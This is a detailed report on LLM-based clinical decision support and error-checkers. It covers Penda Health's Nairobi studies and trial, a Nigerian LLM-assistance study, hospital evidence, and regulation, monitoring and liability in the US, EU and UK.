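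Some of the AI's mistakes came from unfamiliar abbreviations and local conditions. It read "FGC", which Penda's clinicians use for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although such readings are common in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. Only 3.4% of replies contained invented or inaccurate statements, but clinicians told researchers that badly adapted replies made them trust the tool less.

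### Automatic alerts and the 2025 study

Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that clinicians no longer had to ask for advice. The new version checks each part of the record as the clinician finishes it, and responds with a green tick, an optional yellow alert or a red pop-up. Penda added the green tick after testing, because without it clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

Korom and colleagues studied the launch at 15 clinics. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. For the other half it ran hidden, as in a silent trial, so the team could see which alerts it would have raised. The study covered 39,849 visits. A group of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the AI. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error.

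The paper gives the relative reduction in errors and the number of visits needed to avoid one error. The error rates in the last two columns are calculated from those figures.

| Part of the visit | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided | Errors without AI | Errors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 11 | 28% | 19% |
| Tests | 10% | 28 | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 | 35% | 29% |
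| Treatment | 13% | 14 | 57% | 49% |

Isaac Kohane, who wants AI compared with the care patients actually get, praised the study in TIME for testing the tool on thousands of real patients. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* cautioned that unusually high error rates at the start may have inflated the reductions. By the raters' standard, more than half of the visits without AI had a treatment error. A high starting rate increases the number of errors a tool can avoid, but it can't by itself create a difference between two groups that the same raters judged blind.

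A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the notes. By the end of the study, clinicians with the AI wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it, and raters can score the same care higher when the note is fuller. GPT-4.1's ratings of the visits showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that an LLM may rate notes more highly when another LLM has helped to shape them. OpenAI also paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

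The final colour was associated with treatment errors but not with testing errors. Raters found a treatment error in 68% of visits that ended on red for treatment, 54% of those that ended on yellow and even 34% of those that ended on green. For tests, the error rate was about 30% for all three colours.

### The encouragement it needed

In the first month, clinicians who could see the red alerts left them unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who never saw them. To get clinicians to act on the alerts, Penda's managers then chose respected clinicians at each clinic to coach the others, tracked how many of each clinician's visits ended with a red alert, and told clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits ending with a red alert fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who couldn't.

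The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could be chance, and 13% afterwards. Encouraging staff can't explain all of the improvement, because Penda also spent that month fixing slow replies and red alerts that did not always appear. But a hospital that installs a checker and leaves staff to get used to it should expect results closer to the first month's.

Clinicians with the AI also improved on the work they did before seeing any alert in a visit. The share of their visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, with no similar fall in the other group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool taught clinicians to avoid common mistakes, the opposite of the skill loss suspected in the Polish colonoscopy study. Clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid alerts.

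The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the AI and 13.0 without it. One treatment error was avoided per 14 visits, so avoiding each one took about 48 extra minutes of a clinician's time, although the AI also prevented other kinds of error during those visits.

### The randomised trial

Korom and colleagues found no clear difference in how patients felt afterwards, but only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in June 2026, describes a trial designed to measure patient outcomes properly. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI had no part in the design or analysis.

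The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51). Between April and July 2025 they saw 9,691 enrolled patients. Research assistants phoned patients after three days and again after 14, without knowing which group they were in. The main outcome was treatment failure, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two family physicians judged each reported case, also without knowing the patient's group.

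Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08. An odds ratio below 1 favours the AI, so the adjusted result points towards fewer failures with it, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher. Either difference could be due to chance.

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

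The trial randomised clinicians, not patients, so it could not ensure that each clinic contributed equally to both groups. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients with the AI and 401 without it, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 90 with it and 585 without. If treatment failed more often at clinics like Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to the AI, such as sicker patients, the raw total would make the AI look worse than it was.

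Two invented clinics show how this can reverse a result:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic where failures are common | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic where failures are rare | 3 of 200 (1.5%) | 16 of 800 (2.0%) |
| **Both clinics** | **33 of 1,200 (2.75%)** | **32 of 1,200 (2.67%)** |

The AI reduces failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the AI group has more failures overall because most of its patients attended the clinic where failures are common. The trial's statistical model avoids this distortion by estimating a separate baseline failure rate for each clinic and comparing patients with and without AI relative to that baseline. It does the same for each clinician, which prevents a few busy clinicians with many failures from dominating the result.

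This explanation is an inference, because the paper doesn't discuss the reversal or report failures by clinic. It does report that the estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. That is weaker support than 14 independent results would give, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it accounts for differences between the groups, but it depends on the statistical model and is consistent with no effect. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Readers could not tell from that sentence that more patients in the AI group had a treatment failure.

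### Better notes and ignored advice

The panel also rated 2,000 notes. With the AI, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. More concrete measures of care didn't improve. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with the AI and 79% without it, and newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they assessed with the AI and 5.5% without it. Both differences could be chance. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the system.

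The panel then reviewed 1,000 red alerts:

| | Share of 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
| Advice neutral | 4.0% |
| Advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree | 4.2% |
| Clinician followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Clinician followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Clinician did not follow it | 23.2% |
| Panel thought the clinician's response justified | 28.4% |

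The 91.8% is not a positive predictive value, because advice to recheck a temperature can be safe and appropriate even if the note contains no error. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public that about half of the recommendations help and that the rest are seldom wrong.

The panel disapproved of 716 responses. At most 232 of these were refusals and at most 195 were cases of full compliance, so in at least 289 the clinician had followed the advice partly. Clinicians probably often accepted the easy part of good advice, such as adding a line to the history, and did not act on the rest. A hospital that records only whether staff accepted or rejected a flag would miss these partial responses.

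### Why better decisions may not help patients measurably

Many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, as Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. A cold goes away even if the clinician prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic, so a checker that stops the prescription doesn't prevent a treatment failure.

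The two Penda studies together show how small the effect on patients could be. Raters in the 2025 study found treatment errors in about 566 of every 1,000 visits without AI, while the trial found only 20 treatment failures per 1,000 patients. Even if treatment errors had caused every failure, only about one error in 28 would have led to a failure. The AI prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits, so if those errors were no more dangerous than average, it would have prevented at most two or three failures.

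A trial needs a great many patients to detect so small a difference. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the approximate number is:

Patients in each group = 1.5 × 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the rate of the outcome without AI and *p*₂ is the rate with it. The 7.84 comes from the usual statistical thresholds, and the 1.5, taken from the trial, allows for similarities between patients of the same clinician.

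| Effect to detect | Rate without AI | Rate with AI | Patients in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failures halve | 2% | 1% | about 7,000 |
| Treatment failures fall by a quarter | 2% | 1.5% | about 32,000 |
| Treatment failures fall by 13%, as treatment errors did in 2025 | 2% | 1.75% | about 134,000 |
| Deaths and hospital admissions fall by a quarter | 0.4% | 0.3% | about 164,000 |

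The researchers based the trial's size on the top row, adding some patients to cover losses. Few interventions halve treatment failures, so the trial was always likely to miss a realistic benefit. Two outside academics later ran simulations, which indicated that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions. Bilal Mateen of PATH, the non-profit that sponsored the trial, told Michigan Public the figure was about 139,000. The team decided not to extend the trial.

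Fourteen days is also too short for some benefits to appear. Njeri described a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, whom she would have diagnosed with a cold and sent home. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had missed the defect, the boy's cold would probably still have cleared up within two weeks, and a trial like this one would have counted his treatment as a success.

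Patients' behaviour can also make results misleading. In the 2025 study, patients who received unsuitable medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than patients who received only suitable ones (12.3%). Presumably, some patients who don't get the antibiotic they wanted look for it elsewhere. If a study counts further visits as a bad outcome, a checker that prevents unsuitable prescriptions could therefore look worse.

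The two groups in the trial may also have been too similar. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, at the same clinics and one more, so some clinicians in the comparison group had probably already learned from the tool. The researchers added no incentives to act on the alerts, although Korom and colleagues had found that the tool did little without them. The trial therefore measures the effect of a checker that clinicians are free to ignore, as they would be in many hospitals.

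### What "no safety signal" cannot exclude

The trial recorded 33 serious events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the AI. The trial reported no safety signal. These results are reassuring about common harms but are weak evidence about rare ones.

When a trial observes no cases of a harm, the true rate could still be as high as about three divided by the number of patients:

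3 / 4,693 = 0.064%, or about 1 patient in 1,600

Penda has 400,000 visits a year, so a harm that rare would affect about 250 patients annually. The comparison of deaths and hospital admissions is just as imprecise. 14 occurred with the AI and 17 without it, and the 95% interval for the adjusted odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, which is compatible with the AI preventing most of these events or nearly doubling them.

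The count also depends on reviewers recognising the AI's part in a bad outcome, which is easier when it recommended a dangerous drug than when it showed a green tick beside a wrong diagnosis. In the 2025 study, Penda's staff filed seven safety reports for patients whose clinicians had the AI. In three, the tool had failed to suggest a safer course, for example when a clinician prescribed an unsuitable medicine in early pregnancy. Korom and colleagues don't count these as harm from the AI, which is reasonable if the clinician would have done the same without it, but less reasonable if a green tick stopped the clinician from reconsidering.

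One death in each group shows the limits of what alerts can do. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician who had no access to the AI and could not see the several red alerts it had raised. An infant with low oxygen died after the AI had recommended oxygen to a clinician who was supposed to see its alerts. Red alerts did not yet appear reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

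### When the reviewers can examine the patient

Penda's reviewers judged care from what clinicians wrote down. A study in Nigeria suggests that this matters a great deal. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, worked at two outpatient clinics in Kano, where community health workers with three years' training saw 660 patients. Each visit had four steps:

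1. The health worker examined the patient and wrote a plan.
2. An LLM commented on the plan, and the health worker revised it.
3. A physician examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment.
4. The physician compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

An error in the record system meant that physicians saw the plans in a fixed order at first, so the analysis of their ratings uses only the 491 later visits.

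The health workers liked the advice and used it, changing the prescriptions for 54% of patients and the diagnosis for 41%. Three academic physicians who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and the revised plans were no closer to those physicians' own plans.

Laboratory results were consistent with the on-site physicians' judgements. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with matching symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. After the LLM's advice, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more urinary infection and anaemia tests that would have come back negative. They did not detect significantly more disease.

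The LLM made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and those on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were barely better than chance at picking the good ones. Even an accurate AI adds little when its users can't judge its advice, and the people who most need help are often the least able to judge it. The LLM's advice improved when the researchers gave it the symptoms that the physician had recorded, but this closed only a small part of the gap, so missing information in the notes was only part of the problem.

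The Nigerian study doesn't invalidate Penda's results. Its health workers had less clinical training than Penda's clinical officers, said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician, and knew that somebody else would provide the treatment. But the study casts doubt on whether better notes lead to better decisions, as Penda's studies largely assume. Abaluck and colleagues had a reviewer who could notice a swollen abdomen that the note left out, which neither Penda's raters nor the checker could do.

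### Trials inside hospitals

Hospital patients are sicker than Penda's, and their care is harder to check. At Penda, a clinical officer makes most decisions about a patient in one short visit, so a red alert reaches the person who can change those decisions. On a ward, several teams make decisions over days, and the doctor who sees an alert may not be the one who wrote the plan. Richard Riley, another of the trial's authors, told the University of Birmingham that the findings also need testing in richer countries, where the standard of care is already higher.

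Tools with a narrow job, such as the Taiwanese electrocardiogram alert that lowered deaths, have produced the best results in hospitals. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review, cites an American study by Dean and colleagues of a decision-support tool for pneumonia. Among 6,848 patients, the odds of dying within 30 days were 38% lower with the tool, and 17% more patients went straight home. In another American study in the review, by Manz and colleagues, prompts from a machine-learning model raised the share of documented conversations about serious illness from 3.4% to 13.5%. Those prompts addressed an omission, the kind of error LLM checkers most often miss, but documented conversations are a measure of process rather than patient outcomes.

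The review found that tools built into clinicians' normal work did better than passive alerts. Penda's experience with the button fits this finding. A hospital therefore can't assume that an equally accurate pop-up will do as well as the pneumonia tool.

Emergency departments have tried a wider range of tools. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* reviewed 20 studies, eight of which tested a tool in live or prospective use, mostly at one hospital each. Some reported faster treatment of heart attacks or better-targeted antibiotics for urinary infections. Where researchers tested a tool at several sites, it was less accurate than on past records, but deaths among high-risk patients still fell. A tool can therefore still help patients even if it is less accurate at a new hospital.

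None of these successes involved an LLM that reads whole notes and looks for any kind of mistake. SHAKED, the LLM system in the emergency department of a Haifa hospital, comes closer, but its four-week evaluation found no difference in length of stay and was too small to measure harm. The LLM medication reviews in Singapore and England used written cases and past records, so they did not change any patient's prescription. Radiology studies mostly measure detection. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, for example, compared eight models on reports with known errors, then compared the best two with human readers. Such tests can show whether a checker finds mistakes, but not whether radiologists correct them or patients avoid a wrong operation.

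The missing evidence is a randomised trial of such a checker on hospital wards, with harm to patients as the outcome. It could be much smaller than the one Penda would need, because harm is more common in hospital. In the Swiss records, diagnostic errors harmed 12% of patients. By the same formula as before, a trial would need about 4,700 patients to detect a one-quarter reduction in that rate. Doctors on one ward share patients and notes, so the trial would have to randomise whole wards, which could require more patients. It should also include hospitals with different record systems, because otherwise it would provide little evidence about new formats.

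Reviewing the records would be the hardest part. Clinicians who didn't know which wards had the checker would have to read all 4,700 records, and for some patients they would need information from outside the record, as in Kano. If they disagreed as often as the Swiss reviewers did, about 650 cases would need a third opinion.

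## What regulators require and what hospitals do

A hospital can start using an error-checker long before anyone runs a trial on its wards. In the United States, a vendor can sell some checkers without showing any evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. European and British rules cover more of these tools, but they don't clearly require a hospital to measure a checker's accuracy on the hospital's own notes either.

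### United States

In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency reissued on 29 January 2026, explains how it interprets the exemption. Software has to meet all four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
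2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results, discharge summaries and guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Many of a checker's functions would be exempt from the FDA's device rules. The FDA's examples of exempt software include warnings about drug interactions, allergies, duplicate tests, and low potassium in a patient prescribed the heart drug digoxin. Penda's anaemia flag would probably qualify too, because the clinician had time to look at the haemoglobin result. A flag that offers only one correction, such as replacing methotrexate with prednisone, might not meet the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only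 one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

The FDA treats software that reads a record and raises an alarm about sepsis or a stroke as a device, because it thinks a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning behind an urgent warning. An LLM that looks for any kind of mistake is therefore hard to classify. Its flag about a duplicate prescription may be exempt while its flag about missed sepsis in the same note is not. A vendor could stay exempt by instructing the model to ignore emergencies, but clinicians would then lose some of its most valuable flags.

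The FDA recommends that vendors meet the fourth criterion by describing in plain language how they developed and validated the software and where the data came from. It also recommends that the output identify missing, corrupted or unexpected input. In one of the FDA's examples, a vendor trained a mammography follow-up tool on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The FDA still considers the tool a device, partly because clinicians can't see whether the development and validation data were independent, so they can't judge whether the results apply to their own patients.

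That information would help a hospital compare its notes with the vendor's. But the guidance is not binding, and it leaves the comparison to clinicians, who rarely have the time or the data to make it. It does not call for testing the software at the hospital that will use it. It is also unclear on whether an LLM's written explanation counts as the basis for its recommendation, since a model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its answer. A flag that cites a line in the record and a published guideline is more likely to satisfy the guidance.

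On 7 January 2026, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026).

If a checker is a device, its manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the product. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests each must pass and the risks. Later fine-tuning within the plan needs no new application, and a plan can allow for changes that differ between hospitals. Replacing the LLM is harder to describe in advance and may fall outside the plan. The vendor of an exempt checker needs no plan and can replace the model at any time without telling the FDA, as long as the product still meets the four criteria.

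### European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent exemption for advice that a clinician can review. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into Class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Most checkers that comment on a diagnosis or a prescription would therefore need certification. In 2025, the European Commission proposed revising these rules, so the classes may change.

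The AI Act adds to the duties in device law for "high-risk" systems, including medical devices that need an independent assessment. Manufacturers' associations lobbied for these devices to be regulated under device law alone. The final agreement in May 2026 kept both sets of duties, and only a narrow group of devices that manufacturers certify themselves may avoid the AI Act's high-risk duties, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*.

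These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028 for medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for a separate list of uses that includes emergency triage. Systems already on sale by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Medical device vendors therefore have a reason to launch before August 2028 and to argue that later changes are minor. Replacing the underlying LLM looks like a significant change, but the regulation does not settle whether it is one.

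Once the duties apply, developers will have to use data suited to the setting where the system will work, state its accuracy and monitor the system after sale. Hospitals will have to assign trained people to oversee it, monitor how it performs and report risks. A hospital that controls the input data will also have to make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. This duty is the closest the Act comes to regulating data formats. A hospital that gave a checker notes with the drug list cut off might well breach it, but the Act does not require hospitals to measure accuracy in each template.

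The Act may also discourage local fine-tuning, because a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the developer's legal duties. A change does not count as substantial if the developer planned it and the independent body assessed it at the start. A hospital that wants to fine-tune a checker on its own notes should therefore get the developer to include the fine-tuning in the original plan.

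### United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Britain. Its most relevant recent guidance, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), covers AI scribes, which record and summarise consultations. Under this guidance, software that suggests diagnoses or treatments is a medical device, but software that only organises what was said and prompts the clinician about possibly missing data is not. By the same reasoning, a checker that flags an empty allergy field would probably not be a device, but one that questions the diagnosis would be.

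A vendor can't avoid this with a disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" if its advertising implies the opposite. Software is Class IIa and needs independent certification if it supplies decisive information for a diagnosis, or if the vendor claims it can support a clinician's diagnostic work. Other software devices are usually Class I, for which manufacturers declare compliance themselves. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that the decision to leave simple scribes unregulated dismayed doctors and patient advocates, because doctors must then judge the accuracy of products they were never trained to assess.

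English hospitals have a separate duty that applies whether or not the software is a medical device. A mandatory safety standard, DCB0160, requires them to manage the clinical risks of any new or modified health IT system, according to the NHS's *Guidance on Clinical Safety requirements*. Hospitals can also ask the manufacturer for its safety report, as the NHS's AI and Digital Regulations Service explains. Of all these rules, DCB0160 comes closest to requiring a local check. But a hospital could probably comply without measuring the checker's sensitivity, by listing hazards, such as drug codes that fail to convert, and showing how it controls them. The NHS is reviewing the standard, and its consultation closed in September 2026.

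A national commission chaired by Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the Penda trial, proposed larger changes on 10 September 2026. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), it wants new models to start under close supervision and receive fuller authorisation based on their results in real use, with monitoring throughout a product's life. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that manufacturers self-declare many AI products as Class I, so regulators know little about their risks. The commission recognised that AI can perform differently in different settings, which is the main argument for local testing. Its recommendations are not law, and the government has not yet formally responded.

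The table shows how the current rules treat the two kinds of test that matter most for unfamiliar records.

| | Accuracy test at the hospital of use | Test on new data formats | Later changes to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, exempt software | Unmentioned | Unmentioned, though the FDA advises vendors to specify the input and flag unexpected data | No FDA review |
| US, medical device | Not required at each hospital | No general requirement for each hospital's formats | Pre-agreed plan, or a new application if the change is significant |
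| EU | Not required, but hospitals must monitor performance once the AI Act's duties apply | Unmentioned, though hospitals must supply suitable input data | Planned changes allowed, substantial ones need a new assessment |
| UK | Not specified, but English hospitals must assess clinical risks | Unmentioned | Draft rules would allow pre-agreed plans |

The British draft rules date from May 2026. Hogan Lovells' *UK medical devices reform* describes the change plans in those rules as a way to streamline software updates.

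### What hospitals do

Many hospitals test AI on their own patients' data although no law requires it, but many others do not. In Health Affairs, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed data from 2,425 hospitals in a 2023 American Hospital Association survey and found that 65% used predictive models, most of which came from the supplier of the hospital's record system. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. About a quarter of all the hospitals were therefore using predictive models without a local accuracy check.

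Hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they built their own, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger hospital group. Poorer, independent hospitals that bought a finished product were therefore the least likely to test, and their patients and records may differ most from those the developer used. The survey predates most LLM checkers, so current practice may differ. It also counted any local evaluation, so a test on 50 easily obtained records would count the same as a silent trial, which is much stronger evidence.

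Voluntary standards could reach some of the hospitals that the law does not. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group. The guidance makes recommendations in seven areas, including governance, user training and quality monitoring. It is still voluntary, so HealthExec's *Healthcare AI today* overstates the risk when it warns that a hospital with no confidential way for staff to report AI risks may get into trouble with the Joint Commission. However, hospitals tend to take their accreditor's advice seriously.

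Two children's hospitals have taken a cautious approach. Alyx Arnett reports in the trade magazine 24×7 that Stanford Medicine Children's Health first gave its internal chatbot mainly to nonclinical staff, who used it mostly for editing text. Keith Morse, its chief medical informatics officer, wants staff to gain experience with such work before considering LLMs for identifying sepsis or directing care. Boston Children's Hospital requires validation before wide use and monitoring afterwards. Both hospitals have specialist staff, and neither relied on an LLM to check diagnoses.

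NYU Langone Health tested AI-written summaries of hospital stays for 100 of its own general medicine admissions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. Residents changed less of the AI's drafts than of summaries written by physicians, but senior doctors who reviewed the summaries found more errors in those that began as AI drafts. If the hospital had measured only how much residents edited, it would have wrongly judged the tool a success. It has since linked every fact in a summary to the original note, and plans a randomised trial.

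Britain's national commission on AI regulation received 761 responses to its call for evidence, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). Of these, 73% disagreed that the current regulatory framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance, and 61% thought its requirements for clinical evidence were too weak. People often answer such calls because they are dissatisfied, and the figures don't show how many hospitals test their tools.

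### After launch

A checker that passes its local tests can still get worse, because patients, notes and models all change. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic sepsis alerts because the model was raising spurious ones. COVID-19 had changed the mix of patients and weakened the link between fever and bacterial sepsis. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues described the episode in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2021. The hospital had a committee that oversaw its clinical AI and had the authority to stop the alerts.

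A new template or a renamed laboratory code is easier to miss than a pandemic. The staff who maintain the record system may not know that a checker reads the field they are changing, and vendors will struggle to notice the change because they often can't see the hospital's notes. The hospital's technical staff should therefore have to tell whoever oversees the checker about changes to the record system. The vendor should likewise give notice of changes to the model, which the hospital would struggle to detect.

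Felix Busch, a radiologist interviewed by Arnett, suggests asking vendors whether they announce updates and whether the hospital can keep a fixed version, test an update or reverse it. Francisco Rodriguez Campos of ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, points out in the same article that new versions do not always perform better. The *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, from the MHRA's test programme for AI devices, also describes how frequent updates make it hard for regulators to keep a current picture of a product's safety and performance.

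The easiest way to monitor a checker is to count its flags, but this detects only some failures. Suppose, using invented figures, that a checker reads 500 notes a day and 5% of them contain an error.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | True flags per day | False flags per day | All flags per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 85% | 95% | 21 | 24 | 45 |
| Update A | 85% | 90% | 21 | 48 | 69 |
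| Update B | 60% | 95% | 15 | 24 | 39 |
| Update C | 60% | 93.7% | 15 | 30 | 45 |

Chance alone would move the daily total by about 13 in either direction. The hospital would probably notice update A within a day or two, but update B would take a week or more to stand out. Update C would never show up in the count. The checker would miss 10 errors a day instead of four, but extra false flags would exactly replace the true ones it no longer raises.

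To catch update C, the hospital can keep a private set of notes with known answers and run every new version of the checker on it before release. If the set contains 200 errors, the checker would catch about 120 after the update, down from about 170. This test works well for a change of model but can't detect a change in the hospital's own records, since the stored notes keep the old format. To detect that kind of change, clinicians have to review a fresh random sample at intervals, including notes that the checker did not flag, as in a silent trial. The hospital should also review a sample immediately after any change to the record system.

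### Incident reports

Incident reports catch some of what routine monitoring misses but are far from complete. According to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Improving or updating medical devices after deployment*, British manufacturers must assess incidents involving their devices, report them to the MHRA where required and investigate the cause, but they can only do so if somebody tells them about the incident. Errors that a checker misses are harder to trace to it than bad advice it gives, so reports will probably undercount them.

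Device reporting rules mostly don't cover software that isn't classed as a medical device. If an exempt checker in the US or a simple AI scribe in Britain contributes to an injury, the hospital may record the incident internally, but it may never appear in the device regulator's figures. Because nobody knows how many incidents occurred or how often clinicians used the tools, these records can't provide a reliable rate of harm, and an absence of reports is weak evidence that a checker is safe.

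The British commission wants more regular performance reports from manufacturers, fines for companies that break the rules, and a better Yellow Card scheme (the MHRA's system for reporting problems with medicines and devices). HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, announced in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026) that it had already begun investigating AI scribes in hospitals. It considers the scribes' safety implications poorly understood.

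### Legal liability

An AI can't be liable for a mistake in England and Wales because it has no legal personality, as the law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* (2026) explains. A patient who sues has to bring the claim against a person or an organisation, which could be the clinician who accepted the flag, the hospital that chose and monitored the checker, or the company that made it. In the EU, new product liability rules that take effect on 9 December 2026 treat software as a product and can make a manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of negligence.

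Hospitals often hold clinicians responsible for decisions made with AI. Boston Children's, for example, tells its staff they are responsible for any care decision made with its LLM. The British commission wants contracts between manufacturers and hospitals to specify who controls which risks, so that frontline staff do not carry all of them. For an error-checker, the contract should specify who tests a new model version, who pays for the test, and who must switch the checker off if it fails.
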